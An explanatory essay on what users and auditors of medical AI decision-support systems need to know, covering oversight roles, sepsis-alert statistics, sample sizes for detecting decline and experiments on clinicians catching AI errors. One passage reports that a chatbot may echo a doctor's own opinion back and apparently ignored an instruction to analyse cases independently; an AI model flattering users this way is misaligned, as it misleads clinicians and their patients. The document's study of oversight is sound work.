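# The expertise that users and auditors of AI decision-support systems need, with medicine as the main case

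## Users and auditors of decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspected bleeding on brain scans, to point radiologists to suspicious areas in mammograms, and to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In court, a judge deciding on parole may have a score for the prisoner's risk of reoffending. Users and auditors both have to notice when the software is wrong. Users receive the output and decide each case, while auditors examine the system's performance over many cases and take no part in individual decisions.

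Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested in 2023 that users and auditors of AI systems need different expertise. In his example, a doctor who uses a medical AI to help find the best treatment has to be competent both in medicine and in working with the AI. An auditor of an AI system in the same hospital may not need a full medical education, but may need advanced statistical training to detect biases in the treatment recommendations. Laux offered this as a brief illustration in a longer argument about the design of institutions, and gave no evidence for it. A hospital that followed his suggestion could recruit statisticians as auditors without requiring years of clinical training, but if he is wrong, they may miss errors that a clinician would recognise at once.

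### Changing a decision and correcting it afterwards

The example reflects a distinction between two kinds of overseer of an AI system. Laux separates them by whether they have "counterfactual influence", meaning that the initial decision could have come out differently because of them. First-degree overseers have this influence. A doctor is one when she reads a recommendation, weighs it against what she knows of the patient and then decides whether to order antibiotics. Second-degree overseers have no part in the initial decision, but they later review it, audit the system or hear appeals, and they can reverse a decision or get the system changed.

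One system can have overseers in both positions, with one group reviewing the other's decisions. At Meta, which owns Facebook, human moderators are first-degree overseers because they rule on posts that the company's software passes to them. A separate Oversight Board hears appeals, and in 2022 it restored a post that the partly automated system had removed.

It is unclear whether someone who sets an alert threshold counts as an overseer. Most medical alerts start from a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. That person may never see a patient, yet has counterfactual influence on every alert that follows. Laux, who had developers in mind, left it to be settled case by case whether they count as overseers. The same doubt applies to auditors, because one who persuades a hospital to lower its threshold both corrects past performance and shapes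 all later alerts.

Laux has since reworked the distinction with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human "in the loop" to a gate, since no decision comes out without that person's contribution. It compares the human "on the loop" to a switch, since the process runs by itself but the person can step in to stop or alter it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for this corrective position, and only for people with the preparation and the means to intervene. A clinician who approves every recommendation without thinking is therefore in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

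A doctor who receives a sepsis alert can then be described as on the loop or in the loop, depending on the process. She is on the loop for the alerts because the software sends them without anyone's approval, and Baum and Laux also place a clinician working with an early-warning system in intensive care there. But treatment doesn't start until she orders it, so she is in the loop for that decision, like their judge with a recidivism score. The newer vocabulary changes little about the expertise she needs. Under either description she judges one patient at a time, while a weekly audit can alter only future decisions.

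### Layers of oversight in a radiology department

Two positions may be too few for a hospital, where several people with different jobs may be watching the same software. Baum and Laux both belong to the large group from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields that wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight deals with aggregate results over days or weeks, and can lead to retraining the model or to new rules for its use. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

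Gaube and colleagues' medical example is a tool that analyses head CT scans, marks suspected haemorrhages, gives a probability for each and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's list. The table summarises who they assign to each layer.

| Layer | Who | Competences | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Reading head CTs; knowing the tool's intended use, limits and typical failures; weighing its output against the clinical picture under time pressure | Override or ignore an output; escalate the case |
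| Systemic | Senior radiologists, modality leads (who run one type of imaging), clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Clinical risk assessment; audit and incident investigation; understanding how the system behaves | Restrict or suspend the tool; require updates or retraining |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Regulation; audit; safety evaluation | Restrict deployment; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |

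The reporting radiologist is the user. The people in the systemic and compliance layers do the work of auditors, although any system designer among them is partly examining their own product.

Nobody in the systemic layer is there as a statistician. Senior radiologists head the list, and clinical risk assessment is the first competence on it. This is only weak evidence against Laux's suggestion, because co-authors who knew the field filled in a template to show how the framework applies. They did not test which sort of auditor finds more errors. For software that scores video job interviews, the same paper makes the systemic overseer a technician with training in technical benchmarks, which is close to what Laux had in mind. For automated insulin pumps, the paper lists clinicians, safety engineers and data scientists together.

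Gaube and colleagues also stress that the framework describes roles, and that one person may fill more than one. A radiologist who works with the CT tool, overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern to those responsible for the whole system is both a user and a real-time overseer. In a small department, the same senior radiologist might report scans in the morning and review the tool's error log in the afternoon. This is possible under the framework, but Baum and Laux see a risk in it. Taking part in the decisions makes a person familiar with the system, but it can also reduce their critical distance and lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Where the frontline professional has to hold both roles, Baum and Laux recommend a structurally independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level. It therefore makes sense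 to ask what expertise each role requires, even where one person fills two of them.

### A sepsis alert in numbers

A hypothetical hospital illustrates both tasks. It runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients a week, of whom 50 (5%) have sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. The sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis and misses 5. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. It is also 90%, so of the 950 patients without sepsis, 855 correctly get no alert and 95 get a false alarm.

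| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis, which neither percentage gives directly. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. Of the 140 patients with an alert, 45 have sepsis, so the value is 45/140, or 32%. About two alerts in three are false, even though the system is "90% accurate" by every figure in its brochure. The system is still informative, since an alert raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to 32%, and the absence of one lowers it to 5 in 860, or 0.6%.

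Written out in general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If the invented alert is used with the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, it will catch 18 of 20 cases per 1,000 patients and raise 98 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops to 16%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. Where 5% of patients have sepsis, the alert classifies 900 patients in 1,000 correctly, while software that never raised an alarm would classify 950 correctly.

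Real sepsis alerts do worse than the invented one. Epic Systems, which makes electronic patient record software, says the second version of its sepsis model was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. With the threshold set at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%.

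Their results also show the effect of prevalence. The model's specificity was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (96%) than at Oregon Health & Science University (88%), but an alert was less likely to be true in Cleveland (20% against 26%) because sepsis was rarer there. It occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analyzed in Cleveland, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

The result also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same model at three hospitals around Boston. Counting each hospital stay once gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. But the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and evaluating the individual predictions gave a value of about 4%, or 24 false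 alerts for every true one. The invented hospital counts each patient once, which is the more favorable method.

All these measures treat the output as a yes or a no. Many systems also display risk as a percentage, and then calibration matters too. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the software gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 40 of them should have it. If only 20 do, the predicted risk was twice the observed rate.

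A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which both predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers had tested them on two million British patients. The usual measure of ranking is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. QRISK2 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would have preferred NICE Framingham.

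Lowering the threshold in the invented hospital would catch some of the 5 missed patients and add to the 95 false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds, because a missed case and a false alarm almost never do equal harm. They are largely statisticians and methodologists, so people in the auditor's own field recognize this limit on what statistics can settle.

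### What competence covers

Laux's claim is about competence, but oversight can also fail for reasons unrelated to competence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to make a relevant difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (which an exhausted or distracted overseer lacks) and intentions that fit the role. They treat competence separately, as something that makes a person more likely to gain the knowledge, keep the self-control and use the power well.

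In a comparison of users and auditors, competence can reasonably include knowledge, skill and access to the information that the task requires. Knowledge includes what sepsis looks like in a patient after surgery, or why positive predictive value falls when a condition is rare. Skill is the ability to apply such knowledge to a patient or a data set.

Access depends less on the person than on what the hospital lets them see, but the other two achieve little without it. Gaube and colleagues' first precondition for monitoring is that the relevant cues reach the overseer. Suppose the invented hospital gives its auditor only the alert log, which shows 140 alerts for 1,000 patients. To separate the 45 correct alerts from the 95 false alarms, and to find the 5 patients whom the alert missed, the auditor needs a reference standard, the best available determination of who really had sepsis. That has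 to come from the patients' records, and statistical training cannot replace it. A doctor who gets an alert but cannot open the patient's laboratory results is in a similar position.

Authority and motive are separate from expertise. If an auditor tones down a finding to keep a client, the problem is motive, and more training in statistics will not fix it. Authority is the power to act on what one has found. A doctor needs it to disregard an alert, and an auditor needs it to have the system restricted or switched off. If an auditor shows that a sepsis alert misses half the cases on one ward, and management leaves it running unchanged, the patients there are no safer even though the audit was competent.

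## What one case shows and what only many cases show

An auditor who has the records of 1,000 patients can measure how often a sepsis alert fails, but cannot tell a doctor whether the alert now on her screen is one of the failures. The doctor can examine the patient and may be able to answer that question. She sees too few patients, though, to notice that the alert has become less reliable. The argument that users and auditors need different competences starts from this difference in what they can see. It has four premises:

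1. Some failures of a system appear only in figures from many cases.
2. A user sees few cases and rarely learns which patients the system missed.
3. Only someone who knows the patient can recognize certain wrong recommendations.
4. A system's average accuracy does not reveal whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

These premises support the conclusion that users and auditors need different information. But it only follows that they need different skills if each kind of information also takes its own skill to interpret. That seems right, because telling a real decline from bad luck requires statistics, while noticing that a patient looks far sicker than the score suggests requires medical knowledge. The argument doesn't establish how much medicine an auditor needs to know.

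### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose a software update lowers the sensitivity of the invented hospital's alert from 90% to 80%, so that each week it misses 10 of the 50 sepsis patients instead of 5. How many sepsis cases would someone have to check to detect the change?

The answer depends on how much error they will tolerate. By a common convention, the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time when sensitivity has not changed, and should have an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test. The test is one-sided, since it looks only for a decline. The number of sepsis cases needed is then approximately

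n = [(z₁ × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

Because 5% of patients have sepsis, a sample with 69 sepsis cases requires 1,380 patients. The hospital sees that many in about ten days. A clinician with 20 patients a week sees about one sepsis case a week, so she needs about 69 weeks to see 69 cases. The table also includes a smaller and a larger decline.

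| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Sepsis cases needed | Patients needed | Time for the hospital | Time for one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 | 5 weeks | nearly 5 years |
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 | 10 days | 69 weeks |
| 70% | 20 | 400 | 3 days | 20 weeks |

The formula is slightly optimistic because misses can only be counted in whole numbers. With 69 cases, an auditor must wait for 12 misses before raising the alarm to keep the risk of a false alarm within the 5% limit. The risk is then 4%, and the chance of detecting the decline is 75%. The calculation also assumes that the old sensitivity is known exactly.

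A clinician who judges a sepsis alert from only a few cases will often be wrong. In ten weeks she sees about ten patients with sepsis. If the alert works as well as ever, there is a 26% chance that it misses at least two of them. If its sensitivity has dropped to 80%, there is a 38% chance that it misses at most one.

She would notice extra false alarms much sooner. If specificity had fallen from 90% to 80% instead, the formula would again give 69 patients, but these would be patients without sepsis. She sees 19 of those a week, so she would need less than four weeks. Individual users can therefore notice some changes in a system quickly, but they are slow to notice that it has begun to fail on a condition they rarely meet.

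A system can also perform poorly from the start. Epic's first sepsis model ran in hundreds of American hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that earlier research on admitted patients had found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the standard thresholds. Even the later version performs differently from place to place, which cannot be seen from a single patient's case. Wong and colleagues found that to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved from one to the other would have to interpret the same score differently.

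### Seven years of wrong risk scores

QRISK2, which calculates a person's ten-year cardiovascular risk, went wrong for years in SystmOne, a record system that British family doctors use. TPP, which supplies SystmOne, had built the calculator into the software, but some clinical codes were missing, and there were errors in translating between the codes that QRISK2 expected and those that SystmOne used. TPP identified the problem in April 2016, but scores going back to 2009 may have been inaccurate, according to NHS England's letter to the affected practices, which is available in Pulse's *In full*. TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Each doctor had seen only a few of them. The first lists of affected patients, which went back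 only to October 2015, held around 20 per partner in a practice, Pulse reported.

Most of the errors were small, and the regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients to be low. But a single case cannot expose a small error. Suppose a patient got a score of 18% instead of the correct 21%. Nothing about the patient would suggest a mistake. A heart attack six years later would not prove the score wrong either, since 18 in every 100 people with a correct score of 18% have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Yet until 2014 the threshold for offering statins was 20%, so this patient might have gone without treatment.

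A suspicious doctor could have found the fault alone. The fault did not affect scores when a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details by hand, so comparing these scores with the original ones for a few affected patients would have revealed it. A software engineer checking the code translation could also have found it. The case therefore shows how long thousands of users can overlook an error, but it is weaker evidence that finding one takes a statistician.

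### Misses that nobody reports

The estimate of 69 weeks assumes that the clinician eventually learns of every sepsis case, including those without an alert. This is unlikely, because a false alarm gives her something to check, whereas a missed case looks like any other patient without an alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) concluded from a case series and a survey that malfunctions are widespread and often last a long time, and that alerts that fail to appear are particularly difficult to detect. The causes it lists include software upgrades, changed codes and rules disabled by accident.

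Doctors often do not find out what happened to their patients. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes experience as an imperfect source of feedback, because errors may never be discovered and many physicians may treat the same patient. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, clinicians told interviewers that they looked up the charts of patients they were curious or worried about, but otherwise often heard nothing unless the patient came back. Ambulance crews and emergency physicians in Germany have a similar problem. In the survey *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 95.4% of respondents said they would use an official way of learning the hospital's diagnosis if they had one. People who wanted this information may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentage means little.

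If the clinician learns the final diagnosis for only a quarter of her patients, the 69 weeks become more than five years. The problem is worse if the alert influences which cases are diagnosed. Suppose that doctors in the invented hospital investigate every patient with an alert, and that only one in five of the sepsis cases the alert misses is ever correctly diagnosed. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the records then contain 45 cases with an alert and 1 without, so the alert appears to have caught 98%. After sensitivity falls to 80%, they contain 40 with an alert and 2 without, so it appears to have caught 95%. The records therefore show a fall of less than three percentage points when the true fall is ten.

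This distortion can affect auditors as well as users. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. They acknowledge that their results therefore leave out cases that were never treated. If a patient has sepsis but the alert does not fire and the doctors do not recognize the condition, the case is not counted as a miss. Adding more records does not solve this problem, and an auditor needs some knowledge of how hospitals diagnose sepsis to suspect it.

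### What the doctor knows about the patient

The argument so far favors the auditor, but in other situations the user has the advantage because she knows something that never reached the software. For example, doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge how dangerous a patient's gastrointestinal bleeding is. The score adds up points for nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. It doesn't account for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but a doctor in the emergency room can ask whether the patient takes them.

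In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors use such knowledge by studying 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home. Then they paired patients who had identical values for all nine characteristics and calculated how the error rate would have changed if the decisions within each pair had been swapped.

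In most of the 1,000 pairs, the exchange made no difference because the doctors had decided the same way for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In the 44 pairs where it mattered, the exchange would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in only 2. If doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, the split should have been roughly even.

The decision to admit may itself have influenced the outcome, since admitted patients have more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues only partly resolve this problem. At these hospitals, a specialist rather than the emergency physician usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. The follow-up *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reached a similar result, but it used a subsample of the same patients,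 so it adds little independent support.

The same doctors were less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct in 60% of cases, with a sensitivity of 98% compared with the doctors' 99%. So a doctor can have information that the software lacks and still make less accurate decisions overall than a fixed rule with nine inputs. It also took hundreds of patients to establish that the doctors knew something extra. The result could still have been chance with 100 pairs, but it was clear with 250. A single doctor could hardly have been sure of it from her own patients.

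### Why an average does not settle a case

An auditor looking only at the totals would give each of the 140 alerts in the invented hospital's week the same 32% chance of being correct. The auditor may be right about this and still know nothing specific about the patient in bed 12. The doctor has good reason to put the chance much higher if that patient has a fever, falling blood pressure and an infected wound, and can put it much lower if the patient's pulse is fast from having just run up the stairs.

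Average accuracy also doesn't show how useful the system is to a particular doctor. Imagine a doctor who makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and two AI models that also make 100 errors each, so that all three are 90% accurate. The first model is wrong on exactly the cases where she is wrong, so it will never correct her. The second is wrong only on cases that she gets right, so each could catch every error the other makes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make this point about large language models that give clinicians a second opinion, and propose that hospitals measure the overlap in errors before adopting such a tool.

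In a hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The model therefore makes 75 errors, for an accuracy of 92.5%. In 60 of those, the clinician's unaided diagnosis is right, so she has a chance of catching the error if she keeps to her own judgment. In the other 15, she has no such chance because her own diagnosis is also wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases.

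Measuring this overlap takes far more cases than one doctor will see. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, and rejecting the audit as too small if the result is uncertain. At the error rates in their example, a tool whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and only 60% of audits with 20,000. With enough cases, an auditor can estimate how often a doctor is likely to catch the tool's errors, but the doctor still has to catch each one.

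### Doctors listening to heart sounds with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors catch malfunctions, using an AI that became steadily worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians.

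Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers had set the AI's answers by hand but told participants that it had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The answers were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a visual trace from a different recording than the one playing, as another sign that something was wrong.

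Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half had to classify it first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer.

The participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of its errors, since they were more accurate than the AI in every block but the first. But one group committed to answers before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of those unaided answers stayed about level throughout. After the first block, participants did worse with the AI than unaided.

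Judging before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall gain. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers over the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with a supposedly excellent AI began to doubt themselves.

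Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the share rose to 37.5%.

In the last block, ten recordings were enough to reveal the change in the AI's accuracy. A listener who is right 80% of the time unaided, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree on between two and three recordings in ten with an AI that is 90% accurate, and on eight in ten with one that is always wrong. Most participants did not report the change, even though they could have detected it by counting their disagreements with the AI. A user can therefore miss a decline even when her own cases would show it, as well as when she has too few cases, as in the calculation about sepsis.

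### Doctors who saw the results of their decisions

The participants who listened to heart sounds did not learn the correct answer after each recording. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which physicians did get feedback after each case. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was false, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

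In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% |
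| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments the physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better in the group the AI had named. In the second experiment they also believed that a drug with no effect worked.

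The physicians' own decisions helped produce the evidence that misled them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, entirely because physicians gave the drug to more of the first group. A physician who only noticed which patients recovered would think the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. This was even harder in the second experiment, because the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that they recovered as often as the other untreated patients.

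An individual physician who rated the two groups differently can be defended. A typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the recovery rates of those treated could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so nobody could have ruled out a moderate difference between the groups. But chance would have favored each label about equally often, so the average over 105 physicians would have shown no difference. The 18.5-point gap in their ratings therefore reflects trust in the classification.

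That trust may have been reasonable. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease or the drug, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues concede that the results cannot fully distinguish bias from sensible deference to a system in an unfamiliar field. But the physicians also had evidence about the drug from their own patients, and deference alone does not easily explain a rating of 67.6 for a useless treatment. If users need to compare groups correctly to learn from feedback, more of it would help them less than hoped.

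### What users can still notice

Users can discover some failures from a single case, such as a recommendation to treat a man for complications of pregnancy. Other failures become clear after a few cases. If the invented alert stopped firing entirely, two consecutive sepsis patients without an alert would be strong evidence of a fault, because a system with 90% sensitivity would miss both only 1% of the time. A clinician could notice this within a couple of weeks if she learned of both diagnoses.

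Hospitals rely on users to notice errors that arise from their software. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* reports interviews about such errors with staff in an Australian health district. Members of the clinical informatics team said that the errors were difficult to detect without clinicians, and that their investigations often began with a clinician's report. An auditor who dismissed single reports as anecdotes would lose an important source of information. But clinicians can only report what they notice, and it is easy to overlook a patient for whom no alert appeared.

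Doctors would need to do more than talk to one another to make up for the small number of patients each of them sees. Fifty clinicians with 20 patients each would together see the hospital's 1,000 patients a week. At the lower sensitivity, the alert would miss about 14 of their sepsis patients in ten days instead of 7. At least 36 of the 50 clinicians would not have seen a single miss. The others would have seen at least one, but several of them would have seen one before the decline too. To tell 14 misses from 7 with any confidence, the group would have to count all its sepsis patients, including those the alert had caught. That would be a small audit, with the same need for complete records and for someone who can interpret the result.

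The two experiments are more open to doubt, because they removed most of the information clinicians normally have. The participants who listened to heart sounds had no vital signs and could not examine the patient. They knew only the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording was made. The AI also deteriorated within 40 recordings and always in the same order, unlike most failures in practice. The physicians who treated the invented disease had even less information. In contrast, the emergency room physicians who judged bleeding patients could ask about medication, and they distinguished patients whom the score could not. With more information, doctors may well be better at catching a wrong recommendation than these experiments suggest.

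Practice is also harder in some respects. Schlicker and colleagues mention fatigue, competing demands, time pressure, and failures that are subtler or come and go. They conclude that developers and hospitals, which can follow changes across many patients, may be better placed than physicians to detect malfunctions. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians trained in clinical research might be more willing to test a classification against their patients' recoveries, but their experiments did not examine this. The estimate of 69 weeks does not depend on either experiment. It already assumes a clinician who remembers every case, learns every diagnosis and never defers to the software.

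## The user's task of judging one recommendation

A doctor with a sepsis alert on her screen has to decide about one patient, often within minutes. The table divides her task into seven steps, though she may do several at once.

| Step | After a sepsis alert | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Check the intended use | Does the alert cover patients like this one? | The system's stated purpose and limits; what makes this patient unusual |
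| Check the inputs | Are the pulse, temperature and laboratory values right and recent? | Which data the software reads; which values are implausible |
| Form a view | How likely does sepsis seem from the patient alone? | How sepsis looks, and what resembles it |
| Weigh the output | How far should the alert change that view? | The alert's positive predictive value in this hospital; what it already takes into account |
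| Decide | Treat, test further, or look again in an hour? | Benefits and harms of each option |
| Record the reason | Why did she follow or override the alert? | What the next doctor or an auditor will need |
| Report anomalies | Does anything point to a fault in the software? | How the system normally behaves; whom to tell |

Medical training covers only part of the first two steps. Women in labor often have a fast pulse and a raised white cell count without any infection. An obstetrician knows this, but she also has to find out whether the developers of the alert had such patients in mind. The inputs may also be wrong or out of date, for example if a slipped sensor recorded a pulse of 180 or the latest blood test is two days old. Nobody has time to check every value after every alert, so it helps to know which data the software reads and which of those data are often unreliable.

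The third step is more contested. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes "calibrated reliance", in which a doctor first works out her own possible diagnoses, then weighs the software's answer alongside the other evidence and looks into any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a framework, not a tested method, and experiments give little support for this order of steps. Judging first brought no overall gain in the heart-sound experiment. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases, some consulting a customized version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, before answering and others only afterward. Overall scores did not differ significantly (85% and 82%), but those who consulted it first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

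A doctor still has a reason to form a view first, because without one she cannot tell whether the software disagrees with her. But she should be careful about sharing it with a chatbot, which may repeat her own opinion back to her, and she may mistake that for confirmation. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not.

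The record of an override is most useful if it states the facts behind the decision. Unlike "clinical judgment", a note such as "blood pressure fell after morphine, no fever" lets the next doctor check whether the explanation still holds. A recorded reason may also protect the doctor in court. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

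An anomaly is different from a wrong output. An alert that draws on another patient's blood test is an anomaly worth reporting, even if the patient it flags turns out to have sepsis. An ordinary false alarm isn't worth reporting, because two in three of the invented hospital's alerts are false.

### What a bedside finding adds to an alert

A user can work out the fourth step in numbers. Of the 140 patients with an alert in the invented hospital, 45 have sepsis and 95 do not, so the odds of sepsis are 45 to 95. To update these odds after a bedside finding, the user multiplies them by the finding's likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with sepsis who have the finding divided by the share of patients without sepsis who have it.

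Suppose the doctor finds something present in 10% of patients with sepsis and 50% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the odds of sepsis fall to 9 to 95. The probability falls from 32% to 9/104, or about 9%. If she instead finds something present in 50% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it, the ratio is 5. The odds then rise to 225 to 95, and the probability rises to about 70%.

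Whether this changes her decision depends on the harm of each mistake. If leaving sepsis untreated is nine times as harmful as treating a patient who does not have it, she should treat whenever the probability is above 10%. She would already treat at 32%, so the finding that raises the probability to 70% does not change her decision. The finding that lowers it to 9% does, because 9% is just below the threshold. But if that finding's true likelihood ratio is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the probability is 16%, and withholding treatment is a mistake. When the result is this close to the threshold, doing another test or reassessing the patient in an hour may be better than either treating or ruling out treatment now.

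The calculation is only valid if the finding is information that the software has not already used. Suppose that the alert takes the pulse into account, and that patients with a fast pulse are distributed as follows:

| | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse, among all patients | 40 of 50 (80%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 4 |
| Fast pulse, among patients with an alert | 38 of 45 (84%) | 76 of 95 (80%) | 1.06 |

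A fast pulse is a useful sign of sepsis in the hospital as a whole. Among patients with an alert, it adds almost no evidence of sepsis, because it helped to set off most of the alerts, true and false alike. A doctor who multiplied the odds of sepsis by 4 because of a fast pulse would count the pulse twice and arrive at a probability of 65%. The true figure is 38 out of 114, or 33%.

The user contributes mainly by adding information the software lacks, such as a relative's remark that the patient has been confused since morning. A doctor who rereads the laboratory values the software has already used adds much less, unless she finds an error in them. She needs to know the system's inputs to tell which information is new. If the inputs include orders for blood cultures, for example, an alert may partly reflect a colleague's suspicion of infection, and she should not count that suspicion as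 separate evidence.

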